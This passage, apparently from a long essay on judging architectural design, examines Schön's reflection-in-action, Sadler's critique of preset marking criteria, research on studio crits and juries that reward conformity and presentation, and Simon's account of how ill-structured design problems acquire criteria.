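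Someone could test whether oxygen explains the colour by quenching one trigger in ordinary water and another in water boiled to drive off the air, keeping everything else the same. If the two came out alike, the oxygen would not explain the colour. If only the second came out dull, she would have a good reason to keep air in the water, though she would want to repeat the test before changing a factory's process.

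Taste matters here too, since somebody has to decide which colour is right. But once the students have a sample, anyone with normal eyesight can see whether a new trigger matches it. The trigger can still come out grey, however fond the students are of their theory. The students also control the conditions much better than a designer usually can. This makes it Schön's strongest kind of case, but a poor guide to how well his method works for designing a school.

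### Whether Quist could have failed

Quist hypothesizes that his parallel blocks can be made to suit the hill. He reports that they work "slightly" with the contours and decides that this will do, though neither he nor Petra had said beforehand how much would be enough. Almost any row of buildings on a slope will fit it somewhere, so he was almost bound to get that result.

The heights are a better test, because on a much gentler or steeper hill there would have been no nooks, however much Quist liked parallel lines. So he could have found at least one claim in his scheme to be false. For several others, including the value of the gallery, it is hard to say what failure would look like.

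Schön's second question, whether the designer likes what he gets, depends on the designer's appreciative system. Schön borrowed this term from the British writer Geoffrey Vickers for the values and preferences a practitioner uses to judge a result good or bad. He answers the charge that this makes everything subjective by arguing that a person with fairly stable preferences can still be wrong by his own standards. An architect who cares about daylight may draw a reading room, check the section and find that the room would be gloomy. Preferences have to stay fairly constant because a designer who changed them after every move could call any result a success.

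Yet Schön also expects a designer's values to change. In his interview with Bennett, he says that a designer forms "new appreciations and understandings" while making new moves. Often this is just learning, as when Petra came to care about the gallery because Quist had shown her what it could do. But a designer who gives up on a requirement and then decides he never valued it much will describe the experience in the same words. Schön offers no rule for telling the two apart. An observer could at least ask the designer, before a move, what result would make him take it back.

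Ullmark doubts that reflection alone protects designers from misjudging their work, because people tend to look for confirmation of what they already think. He also finds that Schön says little about how a designer gains critical distance. Quist's session with Petra doesn't reduce this doubt, because the only idea that fails in it is hers. Schön also concedes that Quist reflects very little on his own reflection-in-action.

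Designers meet fewer unpleasant surprises as they gain experience. Malinin's *Situated Design-Thinking in Architectural Practice* quotes Schön's own warning that a specialist who repeatedly meets similar cases may fall into "patterns of error" and "parochial narrowness of vision". This makes it harder to defend Schön's way of judging as rigorous. If designers rethink mainly when something goes unexpectedly wrong, and experts are seldom wrong in their expectations or unhappy with their work, then the people whose judgement we trust most will have the least occasion to correct it. An expert may be surprised less often because he is usually right or because he has stopped noticing problems, and from inside the studio it is hard to tell which.

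### The planner who kept his thoughts to himself

Schön gives an example of this failure in chapter 7. A town planner meets a developer who is seeking permission for a project. The planner wants to steer the proposal towards something the town will approve and benefit from, and he sees himself as a go-between who has to keep the trust of both sides. So he hides his strategy, tries to control the meeting without seeming to, and checks his guesses about the other people privately.

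The planner reflects on how the meeting is going and what to try next, but not on whether he should be a go-between at all or whether the secrecy is doing harm. Because nobody else in the room knows what he is assuming, nobody can correct him. Schön calls the result a "self-reinforcing system", in which the planner's way of working protects him from the evidence that would make him change it.

The planner's difficulty is partly that people can hide their reactions. A developer who feels manipulated may stay polite and say nothing, while a trigger comes out grey whether or not the student wants to know. Schön's remedy is for the planner to state his reasoning and invite the others to challenge it. This seems right, but it is a large concession, because Schön now needs other people to supply the surprise, whereas in the Quist session a designer could judge his moves without anyone else's opinion.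 A teacher who overawes his students is in much the same position as the planner, however well he draws.

### The published criticism

Some critics doubt that people really reflect while acting. Yanow and Tsoukas (2009), in *What is Reflection-In-Action?*, point to Schön's account of building a garden gate. When he meets an unexpected problem, he stops and calmly thinks it through. He is still standing beside the gate, but he isn't in the middle of doing anything. Yanow and Tsoukas contrast this with faster work, citing the psychologist Gary Klein's estimate that fire commanders make about 80 per cent of their decisions in less than a minute.

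Schön's reply depends on how long an action lasts. He says it lasts as long as the practitioner can still affect the result, a period he calls the action-present. That may be seconds for a fire commander and months for an architect. By this definition, Schön is still acting when he stops to think about the gate, because he hasn't finished it. This answers the objection for designers, who can usually stop to think. It also makes reflection-in-action less remarkable, since the term then covers much of the ordinary thinking done during a long project.

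Yanow and Tsoukas make a more interesting complaint, that Schön treats surprise as a single thing that happens in the mind. They distinguish three kinds of disruption. A practitioner copes with a malfunction by adjusting on the spot, hardly thinking about it. A temporary breakdown makes him respond deliberately, and a total breakdown forces him to examine explicitly what he is doing. Petra's trouble looks like more than a malfunction, because several weeks of small adjustments had not fixed it. Yanow and Tsoukas add that surprise can be emotional as well as mental, and that a person must be open enough to register it. The need for openness helps to explain the case of the planner, who had reasons not to notice.

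They also say that Schön neglects the standards of a profession. Nurses learn what a "perceptive" colleague is by working with both perceptive and unperceptive nurses, and they learn to care about the difference. If architects acquire their standards in the same way, Quist's liking for the gallery is more than a private whim, because other architects helped to form it and could dispute it. But this doesn't show that the profession's taste is sound, since architects who trained in similar studios may share the same blind spot.

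Malinin sorts the published criticisms of Schön's theory into three groups: vague terms, difficulty putting the theory into practice, and neglect of the social and political setting. Helena Webster's 2008 criticism, which comes from architectural education, falls into the first and third groups. Malinin replies that Schön's main ideas agree with later work in psychology and neuroscience. Quist appears to think with his pencil, much as psychologists now say that people use objects around them to do part of their thinking. One theory describes the brain as a prediction machine that attends most to what it did not expect, which is close to Schön's account of surprise.

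Malinin's comparison makes it more plausible that Schön described something real, but it does not show that people who think this way judge well. Someone with bad taste can also think by drawing, and a brain that compares expectations with results can start from bad expectations. The comparison also does not answer the complaint about the social setting. Petra has good reason to agree with Quist, who is her teacher, and no theory of drawing explains what she would have felt able to say if she had disliked the gallery.

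The vagueness comes partly from Schön's use of "reflection" for several things. In a talk, Schön (1992) described a designer who "sees", "moves" and "sees" again, and said that this conversation with the materials becomes reflective only at its best. *It's complicated*, a 2022 conference paper, returns to the philosopher John Dewey, whose theory of inquiry was the subject of Schön's doctoral thesis, to clarify the point. It concludes that reflection-in-action differs from reflection on reflection-in-action, and offers a diagram to help designers with the second. The distinction fits Quist's session. He adjusts his scheme as he goes, which is the ordinary conversation, but hardly examines how he does it. A reviewer who wants to know why he preferred the gallery to the alternatives would have to ask him for that examination.

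### Where a designer can be wrong

Schön's defence best supports the claim that a person can learn by making a change and looking honestly at what happens, without starting from a theory or a list of criteria. The examples of the trigger, the paintbrush and the terraces, where the height of the hill limited what Quist could do, all show this. In these cases anyone can repeat the test, and the maker's enthusiasm doesn't change the result. The defence also supports the less obvious claim that choosing the problem is part of the work, and that a designer can do it well or badly.

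The case for rigor is much weaker where the only possible objection is that someone dislikes the result. The gallery might be a fine idea, but Quist invented it, drew it and approved it within a few minutes, with nobody present who was likely to object. Most designs, like this one, mix matters of taste with claims that can be tested, so knowing that a verdict came from reflection-in-action gives an outsider little idea how far to trust it. It helps more to know which parts the designer tested, what result would have changed his mind, and whether anyone present was free to disagree.

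## The case for the crit and the jury as judges of design

When Quist approved his own gallery, only a student was there to object. On a jury, several architects judge a design that none of them drew. The jury's defenders think this is the best available way to judge qualities that nobody can test, but they first have to explain why a school shouldn't write down its criteria and mark each project against them.

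### Why a list of criteria runs out

Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on university assessment, gives a detailed answer in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). His argument covers design projects, essays, performances and any other task where two very different answers can deserve the same grade. He leaves out tasks where the criteria cover everything that matters. For example, if students devise a method for solving a class of technical problems, a marker can check whether it works, how long it takes and whether it handles awkward cases, and there may be nothing left to judge.

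For the other tasks, Sadler says that markers using a rubric are supposed to score each criterion separately and then combine the scores, but hardly anyone goes through a piece of work eight times, once for each criterion. Markers go through it once, forming a view of the whole and noticing particular things on the way, and fill in the rubric afterwards. He cites a 1963 book on research into writing that described beginners who chose a total first and then divided the points to match it.

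The scores for each criterion can conflict with the marker's overall view of a project. A project that strikes the marker as brilliant may miss full marks because it is not outstanding on every criterion, while another may do well on every criterion and still be mediocre. Sadler says many markers trust their overall view and adjust the scores until the total agrees with it. They are reluctant to talk about this because a student might call it fudging.

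Sometimes the marker knows that her overall judgement differs from the score because the work has a merit the list omits. Suppose the criteria for a branch library cover daylight, circulation, structure and drawing, and one student has extended the roof so that people waiting for a bus can shelter under it and wander in. Strictly, the marker has to ignore this idea, which nobody thought to ask for, because a school that hands out a list of criteria has promised to use no others. She could add a few marks under "structure", but that would give the student a false reason for the grade, and the school adopted the list to make its reasons visible.

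The school could add the bus shelter to next year's list, but Sadler doubts that this would solve much. Published lists for marking essays usually have between six and twelve criteria. He once collected more than fifty from such lists and could have found more. The criteria in longer lists also overlap. They may look separate when the teacher writes them but begin to merge when applied to a piece of work, so a marker who has scored "concept" and "organisation" may find nothing left to score under "coherence". Some qualities can't be listed at all, because people recognise them but have no words for them.

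He proposes a demanding test of whether a list of criteria is good enough. Every clearly outstanding work must excel on every criterion, and every work that is strong on every criterion must be good. A school could try this on its past projects, but it would have to rely on experienced teachers to say which projects were outstanding, and the list was supposed to replace their judgement.

### The trouble with adding up

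Even a complete list of criteria needs a rule for combining the scores. The Philippine forms showed that changing the weights can change the winner. Sadler also objects to adding scores at all, because a sum lets strength on one criterion make up for any weakness on another.

A jury might mark two libraries on five equally weighted criteria. The first earns 90 on four of them and 20 on access, because wheelchair users cannot get through the front door. The second earns 74 on all five. The first ranks higher, with an average of (4 × 90 + 20) ÷ 5 = 76. A juror who thinks a public library must be open to everyone would put the second ahead, however well the first did on the other criteria. She is applying what Sadler calls a conjunctive rule, under which a work must reach a minimum on every criterion. Under a disjunctive rule, one sufficiently outstanding quality is enough. Sadler suspects that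 markers use such rules without noticing, and perhaps use different ones for different grades.

A school could write a minimum for access into its form, much as the École threw out projects that exceeded the site, so the example counts against adding up scores but not against written criteria. Sadler's point about interactions is harder to answer. A low ceiling can make a reading corner cosy, and dark walls can suit a tall hall, but a low, dark room feels like a cellar. Six criteria can combine in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, too many for anyone to write a rule for each. A juror looking at the section can see that the room will be gloomy, though Sadler admits that it isn't clear how many such combinations a human brain can handle.

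He calls the general condition indeterminacy. A fixed list of criteria and a fixed rule cannot always produce the right grade, however carefully the marker follows them. Explaining the criteria more clearly would remove ambiguity, but it wouldn't supply a missing criterion or show how two criteria interact.

Sadler developed these observations in conversations with academics, some of whom recognised the problems at once and others only when they next marked something. That is reasonable evidence that the problems occur, but he gives no figures on how often. The argument is also incomplete as a defence of juries. When a total contradicts an overall verdict, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Sadler acknowledges that indeterminacy does not by itself make the case for holistic judgement, and he lists the known faults of holistic marking. Markers grow tired,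 mark a middling project down after several good ones, favour students they like, and become more lenient or severe as they work through the pile. Some are biased by race or sex.

His positive claim is only that a holistic judge who does the job properly can take in every relevant quality and the ways they combine, so the "fuller" account of the work is the truer one. I would add that the judge must leave out anything irrelevant, such as the student's accent, which a fuller impression can also include.

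Sadler also concedes that in some fields a simple formula predicts as well as experts do, or better. He thinks this doesn't apply to student work, because those fields have an independent result to check predictions against, such as a pathology test, and marking has none. That protects juries from the comparison, but it also leaves them without such a result to support their judgments.

### Seeing a quality and getting others to see it

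Lymer (2010), in *The work of critique in architectural education*, uses John Dewey's writing on art criticism to explain why judging without set criteria need not be just a personal reaction. Dewey pointed out that a child who can handle a yardstick can measure as well as an adult, but can't judge a work of art as well. But he also rejected the idea that a critic only reports feelings. He saw a judgement as a kind of hypothesis about qualities that the object really has, and thought a critic's job was to help other people perceive them.

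Elliot Eisner, an American professor of art and education who built on Dewey, distinguished connoisseurship from criticism. Connoisseurship is the trained ability to notice and appreciate fine differences, which a wine taster can have without ever describing a wine. Criticism is putting what the connoisseur notices into words so that others can notice it too. A juror who knows which library design is best but can't say anything about it may grade fairly, but doesn't help the student much.

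Eisner's division also suggests a way to check a juror's remark. Suppose a juror says that the library "turns its back on the street". The student and the other jurors can look at the elevation and see whether the long blank wall and the door at the side support this. If none of them can see it, the remark probably reflects the juror more than the building. The check is far from perfect, because people tend to see what a respected person has just told them to look for, but a mark without comments gives them even less to check.

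### What critics do in the talk

Most research on crits relies on what students and teachers report afterwards. Lymer instead video-recorded final critiques at a Swedish school of architecture, where students presented projects they had worked on for weeks or months, and other students, teachers and visiting architects responded. One of the four studies in Lymer's thesis examines how critics compare students' stated intentions with their drawings and discuss where the two don't match.

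The student's own aim gives the jury a criterion that no scoring form could include. If she says her library should welcome the whole neighbourhood, a critic can point out that the only entrance is up eight steps at the back. Jurors can see that the plan defeats her aim even if they don't share it.

A student could take advantage of this by choosing an easy aim. In Askland, Ostwald and Williams's *Assessing Creativity* (2012), a book on marking design work in universities, Ranulph Glanville, who taught design in several countries, repeats an answer he heard in his first term as a student in London. A critic called Sam Stevens said that a critic can either work out what the student is trying to achieve and judge how well it has gone, or question the aim itself. Questioning the aim is harder to do fairly, because the critic has to bring in his own values.

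The critics in Lymer's recordings discussed how a building looked, whether its construction was sound and whether people could use it. Lymer also mentions Dana Cuff's observation that critics often stand in for users, acting out what a user would see or do. A juror who goes through the plan as a parent with a pushchair may find a problem that nobody had thought to list. But he is still an architect guessing about parents, so the value of his guess depends on how well he knows them.

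Lymer's thesis shows how critics at one school reason in front of a drawing. It does not test whether their judgements were right, which was not its aim.

Uluoğlu (2000), in *Design knowledge communicated in studio critiques*, analysed crits to find out what knowledge they pass to students, and concluded that this knowledge has a general side and a personal side that have to be understood together. Sagun and Demirkan report that Uluoğlu thought the content that fills a crit's structure varies from person to person. Uluoğlu then turned this analysis into teaching tools and tried them in a second-year studio. The tools fell short mainly in relating the abstract to the concrete, and thinking to doing, so a later version of the studio added tools that tied conceptual work to particular cases.

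This gives defenders of the crit some support, because a student who knows the general principle may still need somebody to show her what it means for the wall she has just drawn. But if much of the content is personal, what she learns depends heavily on who teaches her, which is a reason to have more than one critic.

### What a panel adds to one teacher

Jurors from outside the course don't know that a student was ill in March, or that her scheme is much better than her previous one, so they are less prone to the favouritism that Sadler lists among the faults of holistic marking. They see roughly what a client would see. But they know the project only through a short presentation, and may miss something that her teacher understood weeks earlier.

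A panel also makes one person's blind spots easier to notice. Schön's planner could not find out that his assumptions were wrong because he kept them to himself. A juror has to state a view in front of colleagues who may contradict it. Jurors from different fields should notice more of each other's blind spots than jurors who think alike, and a little evidence from software design supports this. For *CritiqueCrew*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed designers, product managers and engineers about their own critiques. One engineer recalled objecting when a designer wanted an unusual font for visual effect, because it broke the coding conventions and would make the product harder to maintain. A panel of designers might not have considered that.

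Chen and colleagues then built an AI tool that criticises screen designs from the viewpoints of a user-experience specialist, a product manager and an engineer. In two controlled studies with 48 people in all, they compared it with an ordinary automatic checker and with a version that had one all-round expert. They report that users trusted the separate roles more than the single expert and felt more creatively supported by them. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of having several viewpoints. But greater trust doesn't show that the criticism was more accurate, and a program playing three roles is a poor substitute for three people who have spent their careers in different jobs.

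Glanville makes a bolder claim for panels. In years of sitting on them, he rarely saw critics disagree about how good a project was, even when their backgrounds and interests were very different. He admits he doesn't know why. He concludes that peers can recognise quality although nobody can define it by a list, since each item on the list would be another quality in need of definition. His claim about definition is too strong, because a definition can stop at something people can check, such as the width of a door. The claim is more convincing for words like "coherent", whose explanations do tend to need explaining.

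Glanville also says that a fierce fight between jurors can unnerve a student and may damage her confidence, but that disagreement need not do harm, because it reflects the real world of design and leaves her to decide what to believe. His two claims are compatible if jurors agree about the level of the work and disagree about the reasons. Sadler noticed the same pattern among markers using rubrics, who often gave the same total but different scores on the separate criteria. Part of his explanation was that many different sets of scores add up to a middling total. That can't explain agreement on a panel that never adds up scores, though jurors who hear one another may also converge. Glanville's report is one experienced man's memory, and to test it, jurors would have to write down separate marks before the discussion.

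Finally, the student is in the room and can reply. If a juror misreads the section and thinks the reading room has no windows, she can show him the skylight, which she couldn't do with a form that arrives a week later. Glanville says the student is part of the process that forms the judgement. He adds that students are often nervous and defensive, and that critics sometimes hide a serious objection in a polite hedge. When the panel divides the session into a presentation, comments and a summing-up, the student may get little chance to reply. He suggests that the chair or a fellow student write a report afterwards. The report would help with hedged objections only if someone at the crit had understood them.

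### Three jobs in one session

A crit can improve the work, teach a standard and decide a grade, and schools often expect all three in the same quarter of an hour. The case for the crit is not equally strong for each purpose. *Redesigning the Design Crit*, a research report from New Zealand, describes the crit's aim as ungraded spoken feedback, which may guide unfinished work or sum up finished work, but at the Philippine juries each juror filled in a score.

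The crit is best for improving the work. A critic can help by finding one thing that matters, even if his view is incomplete or unbalanced. The student can try his suggestion on tracing paper and discard it if it doesn't work. In Lymer's recordings, critics treated even finished projects as open to improvement. But a final jury comes when there is no time left to improve anything, so this argument supports desk crits and interim reviews much more than it supports final juries.

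The crit and the jury can be defended fairly well as ways of teaching a standard, if the students do some of the judging. Sadler thinks there are limits to what anybody can learn by being told. He recommends that students judge several pieces of work, each as a whole, and then write down their reasons. The pieces should include other students' work and an anonymous answer by the teacher. Students would find that many pieces don't answer the question, that very different answers can be equally good, and that a polished piece can fail to hold together. A class watching twenty juries could learn much the same, if the students can see the drawings and pay attention.

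Critics left to themselves may not make their standards very clear. Petra, for example, had to infer most of Quist's standards from his drawings. Some students will pick up tacit standards like these from examples, as a defender of the crit could argue, but the others have no way to find out what they missed. In *Reflections on studio-based learning*, Megahed (2018) surveyed architecture students in Egypt and recommended setting clear goals for critiques and combining criticism from professionals, the group, other students and the student herself.

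The defence is weakest when the jury has to decide a grade. Sadler shows that a form can give the wrong grade, which doesn't mean that a jury will give the right one. A student can test a suggestion by redrawing the plan, but she has no similar way to test a grade of 68. Glanville's remedy for a bad verdict is some monitoring, together with honesty and humility in the jurors. These are good qualities, but a student who thinks her grade is unfair needs something she can appeal to.

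Grading also gets in the way of the other two jobs. A student who knows the panel will mark her has a reason to defend even the decisions she doubts, just when it would help her most to talk about them. The École kept criticism separate from grading, with the patron criticising work in the atelier and the jury marking it behind closed doors. Its students got no explanation of their marks, which is a serious fault, but they could show the patron a bad drawing without losing a medal for it.

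## The case that juries reward conformity and performance

Students at one British school of architecture could also show a jury weak work without losing marks, because the jury at the end of each project only gave feedback and examiners marked portfolios at the end of the year. Yet Webster (2007), who followed these juries for a year, reports in *The Analytics of Power* that students hid their doubts, tried to look confident and agreed with criticism they hadn't understood.

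### A year in one school

The school had about five hundred students, who worked in ateliers with very different ideas about architecture. Webster watched 60 students present at nine juries, three each in the first, third and sixth years. She interviewed three students from each jury, 27 in all, before and after it, and talked to critics straight afterwards.

Her approach comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Discipline and Punish* he argued that modern institutions such as prisons and schools shape people by watching them, comparing them with a norm and examining them, until they begin to police themselves. Webster therefore looked at how the jury's routine affected students before any critic spoke. Students had heard stories such as one about Mies van der Rohe, the German-American modernist, ripping drawings off the wall. Half of those she interviewed had worked all night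 beforehand. They presented to a front row of chairs that everyone knew were for the critics, who then replied in a vocabulary that most students had not mastered. Nobody from outside architecture sat on any of the nine juries.

Webster's observations are useful even to a reader who rejects Foucault. All the critics told her they were there to help students learn through dialogue, but most of what she saw was the opposite. About a fifth of the students in each group already talked and drew like architects, and critics treated them as colleagues and spent time developing their ideas. With the weakest students, many critics interrupted, gave orders and used words like "rubbish" and "incompetent". One corrected a third-year student's drawings with a red pen. Webster counted only three critics out of nine who clearly helped very weak students, by asking questions to find the problem and suggesting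 remedies. Some of the others admitted they came mainly for the conversation about architecture.

Seven of the 27 students said the jury had motivated them, and twelve said it had done the opposite.

Most students coped through what Webster calls passive compliance. They followed their tutors' instructions from week to week without really understanding them, and acted as if they agreed at the jury to avoid "being shown up". The most able students complied deliberately. They described a game in which doing well meant adopting the tutor's idea of architecture, even if they didn't wholly believe in it. They expected to pass through several ateliers and keep the "best bits" of each.

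Very few students argued. One third-year student justified her design by Feng Shui, the Chinese tradition of arranging buildings to bring good fortune, and a critic called it "mystical mumbo jumbo". He may have been right about Feng Shui, but in Webster's account the critics dismissed the source of the idea rather than its effect on the building.

Webster thinks students learn from all this to work very long hours, compete, stick together and present with confidence. She warns against mistaking their compliance for consent, because in private many did not accept what they had nodded at. If she is right, juries are less effective at imposing a taste than some opponents fear, but they are also poor at teaching, since a student who pretends to understand cannot get an explanation.

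Webster describes the best students as those who already had an architect's knowledge and skills, along with an architect's manner, vocabulary, taste and deference. Because the same students had all of these, her study cannot show whether the critics were responding to better designs or to how the students spoke and behaved, and the critics may not have known either.

### What students said when asked

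Kathryn Anthony, who teaches architecture at the University of Illinois, had collected students' views on a larger scale. In *EDRA As A Springboard For Design Juries On Trial, Designing For Diversity*, she recalls serving on juries early in her career and watching students hold back anger and tears. Her research, published in the article "Private Reactions to Public Criticism" (1987) and the book *Design Juries on Trial* (1991), drew on surveys and interviews with more than nine hundred students, teachers and award-winning designers. Salama and El-Attar (2010) report in *Student Perceptions of the Architectural Design Jury* that she also observed juries systematically and used diaries.

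Many students told Anthony that they had learned less from criticism at the final jury than from informal discussions with their tutors during the project. A main reason for their dissatisfaction was that nobody had established what the jury was for. According to Salama and El-Attar, Anthony and a later researcher also found that many students could remember nothing about the projects shown just before or after their own, because they were exhausted, nervous and worried about their grades. This makes it less likely that a class will learn a standard by watching twenty juries in a row. Anthony also found what she called disturbing differences in how men and women perceived juries.

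Salama and El-Attar group Anthony with several writers who think the seating puts the student's work on trial. One of these writers adds that students who get defensive tend to provoke further attacks.

Students may misjudge what they learned, and a friendly talk at a desk could easily feel more useful than it was. Their preference for earlier discussions is still credible, because those comments come in time to change the design.

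Salama and El-Attar asked about performance more directly. In 1999, students in their research methods class in Cairo surveyed 209 architecture students at four other Egyptian universities. Almost 72 per cent thought impressive presentation techniques strongly affected the final grade, whatever the ideas behind the design, and over 90 per cent thought the jurors' personal impressions did. Many Egyptian schools still judged most projects behind closed doors, so for these students "presentation" must often have meant the drawings alone.

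In 2005, after complaints about juries at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, Salama and El-Attar questioned 38 students. Asked to choose from a list the skills they had gained, the students most often picked verbal presentation for final juries, and criticising and assessing architectural projects for interim juries. Some added that they had learned to play with words to impress the jurors. Three-quarters said that the priorities their teachers had stressed all term changed during the jury.

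These are students' opinions, and a student with a poor grade has a reason to blame another student's beautiful drawings. The Saudi students also came from a school where people were already complaining. Still, general discontent doesn't easily explain why the same students judged interim and final juries differently, and that difference resembles what Anthony heard in the United States.

Jurors have their own reasons to perform. An essay on the architecture website ArchDaily pointed out that critics speak in front of friends, rivals, senior staff and possible employers, and feel they must sound clever. Just over half of the Saudi students described the mood among their jurors as competitive. At a 1993 Harvard round table quoted by Salama and El-Attar, one participant recalled discussions that fascinated the jurors while the students "didn't know what the hell was going on".

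### Pleasing the judge and designing well

The opponents' best argument is that jurors often can't tell which students have learned to design. If they are right, the faults described above matter more.

The case starts from an unstated standard. In Nigeria, Alagbe, Oluwatayo and colleagues (2015) write in *Difference in grading parameters in architectural schools* that jurors rarely tell students how they grade a master's degree. Suppose a teacher praises every library whose door faces the street and never says why. One student works out that visitors find a door more easily when it faces the direction they come from. Another notices only that this teacher likes doors on the street. Both have a reason to please him because he has authority over them. In the next project both put the door on the street, and he praises them both.

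Suppose that 50 of 100 students understand the reason for putting the door on the street and 50 do not, and that 45 in each group draw it there. The jury sees 90 designs with the approved door, and half of them come from students who understand the reason. That is the same proportion as in the whole class, so the jury cannot tell from the door whether a student understands the reason.

An awkward site would separate the students who understood the reason for putting the door on the street from those who didn't. If the street were a fast road and most visitors came through a park behind the library, the same reason would favour a door on the park. If 40 of the students who understood moved the door and only 10 of the others did, four out of five doors on the park would come from students who understood.

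But this works only if the juror can see that moving the door was right. A juror who knows only the habit would mark down the 50 students who moved the door, even though most of them had understood. He may well have learned the habit as a student from someone who never explained it.

Schön checked whether his doctoral students' sense of quality came close to his own, and this check has the same weakness. A student's agreement with her teacher is very weak evidence that the teacher's standard is good or that she has understood it, though this weakness doesn't prove that Schön's standard was bad.

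Quist cut short Petra's question about the library, and soon afterwards she said that his scheme made much more sense than hers. She may have seen that it did, or only that it pleased her teacher, who would sit on her final jury. We would expect her to say the same thing in either case, so her agreement isn't evidence for the gallery.

The argument doesn't apply to the heights of the terraces, which Petra could have checked for herself even if Quist had been extremely domineering.

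### What defenders can reply

People learn many skills by copying first and understanding later, so a student who imitates her teacher this year may understand the approach next year. One of Webster's final-year students said that there was always something valuable to learn by following the tutor. Salama and El-Attar's figures also suggest that most students do not simply copy. Only 11.6 per cent of the Egyptian students said that they emulated their teachers' style to secure a good grade, while about 74 per cent said that they tried to combine it with their own understanding of the problem. Some students may have been reluctant to admit to copying, even to other students, but a large majority at least thought that they were doing more than that.

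Architects have to present their work to clients and planning committees, so a defender could add that learning to present is useful. That is a good reason to teach presentation and to say how much it counts, but it doesn't excuse a panel that lets presentation affect its judgment while believing it is judging only the library designs.

Anthony (2023), in *Rethinking the Crit*, says that design reviews can be exhilarating when they go well. Webster found that juries helped the students who could already talk to critics as near-equals, but this is weak support for juries because those students needed the help least.

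### Student-led reviews

If the juror's authority causes the trouble, a school can remove the jurors. Parnell had tried student-led reviews in Britain by 2000, and Smith tested the idea at Liverpool John Moores with eight volunteers from a final-year class of 71. The volunteers held two sessions, two weeks apart, in the middle of their final project. Each student presented to the other seven, while a tutor sat at the back, kept time and gave no opinions. Afterwards all eight answered a written questionnaire.

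All eight students said the feedback had helped their projects. Several found it easier to explain themselves in the calmer room. Six went on to question their own work the way they had questioned other people's, by their own account, which is probably the best result in the study. But half thought their classmates lacked the experience to go as deep as a tutor. Two prepared less work than they would have for a normal review, and one left without a clear direction. All eight wanted student reviews to add to tutors' reviews, not replace them.

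The eight volunteers were probably keener than the rest of the class, and only one was a woman, although women made up 36 per cent of the class. Smith also reports research at another school in which students rated peer critique lowest of five kinds for how much they learned from it. The sessions seem to have removed much of the fear and the need to please the critics. But the students had spent almost three years at the same school, so they could have passed its habits on to one another. Tutors would also still grade the work, which Smith suggests is partly why students value tutors' comments.

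### Taking away the grade

Salama and El-Attar recommend weakening or removing the outside jurors' power to grade. Yet nearly 89 per cent of the Egyptian students wanted outside jurors, and many said this would make the result more objective. If only the studio teacher grades, the student has to please one person instead of several, and that person's tastes are the ones she knows best.

Webster's school had gone further and given no grades at the jury. All nine students whose rankings she reports still put "judgment on individual performance" first among the jury's purposes. One reason may be that the school had only moved the grade to the portfolio examination, where students expected some of their critics to have a say. Webster had no graded juries for comparison, so the students might have been even more defensive if marks had been at stake. Even without a grade, a student may not want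 to look foolish in front of her class and an architect she hopes to work for.

### Putting the criticism in writing

Thirty of the 38 Saudi students said they usually received criticism only by word of mouth, and the students wanted it in writing. Written comments help a student who has been up all night, because she can reread them, ask another teacher whether they are right, and compare them with what the same juror wrote about someone else. Over a few years, a school could also use them to check whether a juror consistently favored a particular feature, such as a library door on the street.

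Writing can also change who gets to speak. In Architect's *2021 AIA/ACSA Topaz Medallion*, an interview about winning a national teaching award, Anthony said the chat in online reviews, where students, teachers and guests can all type criticism while someone presents, is "a great equalizer". That is a teacher's impression, and students may still be careful about what they type under their own names with their tutor reading.

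Webster's school already gave students written feedback sheets, but these alone did not fix the problems with its juries. A comment like "the concept needs more clarity" is no clearer in writing than it is aloud, and if a comment is based on a juror's private preference, the written version will be too.

### Replacing the final jury

Webster doubted that such repairs would be enough and proposed dropping the automatic jury at the end of every project. Instead, the school could mark the end of a project with an exhibition, set up small peer reviews and self-assessments with explicit criteria, and explain the portfolio results to each student in a tutorial. It could also invite clients and technical experts to talk to students individually or in small groups. The school planned to introduce several of these changes in 2006–07.

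Nobody has compared these formats by what students go on to design. Sara and Parnell, in *Fear and Learning in the Architectural Crit*, recorded students' experiences of the crit and developed alternatives, as part of a project meant to improve how architects get on with clients and users. In New Zealand, *Redesigning the Design Crit* relied on student focus groups to judge its new formats. Such studies can show that a format frightens students less, but a less frightening review could also teach students to please their reviewers.

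Webster's plan to invite clients addresses conformity most directly, because it brings in people whose taste the students have not spent years learning. If a librarian said that nobody would find the door, a student could not defend the design by appealing to the school's preferred style. The plan does less about performance, since she could still try to charm the librarian.

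## The case for writing the criteria down

A student who fails to win over the jury has little to appeal to unless someone wrote down the requirements beforehand. If the brief for the branch library says that a wheelchair user must be able to reach every floor, she can point to the lift, and a person who missed the jury can check the drawing. Defenders of the jury can accept this. Advocates of explicit criteria must also show that written standards can cover a large part of what makes a design good, and that judges who use them do better than judges who don't.

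### How a vague problem gets its criteria

Herbert Simon gave the best argument that such standards exist. He saw design as a search, a view Schön rejected, in which the designer changes a design step by step until it satisfies a set of constraints. An architect starts with hardly any constraints, a difficulty Simon (1973) accepted in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. The others require, roughly, that the solver can set out all the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge, can predict exactly what each move will do in the real world, and can do all this with a practical amount of computing.

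Designing a house meets almost none of these conditions. It has no definite test at the start, and nobody could list everything an architect might consider. Simon's examples range from geodesic domes to ice. Even a model predicts the real building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend.

Simon answers that the architect never works on the whole problem at once. The client supplies a few needs and a budget, which Simon expects her to multiply by 1.5 or 2. Thinking about a house then reminds her to settle the plot, the number of floors and the type of frame. When she gets to the heating, she remembers or looks up the requirement to keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. Suppose the house has 4,000 square feet of outside surface, and each square foot loses 0.1 BTU an hour for every degree of difference.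 At a 75-degree difference, the system must deliver 0.1 × 4,000 × 75 = 30,000 BTU an hour, and one that delivers less fails, whoever designed it. While she works on the heating, the architect has a well-structured problem, although the house as a whole is still ill-structured.

He compares this with an account of how the British navy designed a battleship in the early twentieth century. The Sea Lords specified the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms. Naval constructors drew an approximate hull, and then engineers, gunnery officers, torpedo specialists and others each added their requirements in turn. Late in the process the requirements clashed, and the departments met to agree on compromises. Some fourteen departments took part, each with a fairly well-structured task.

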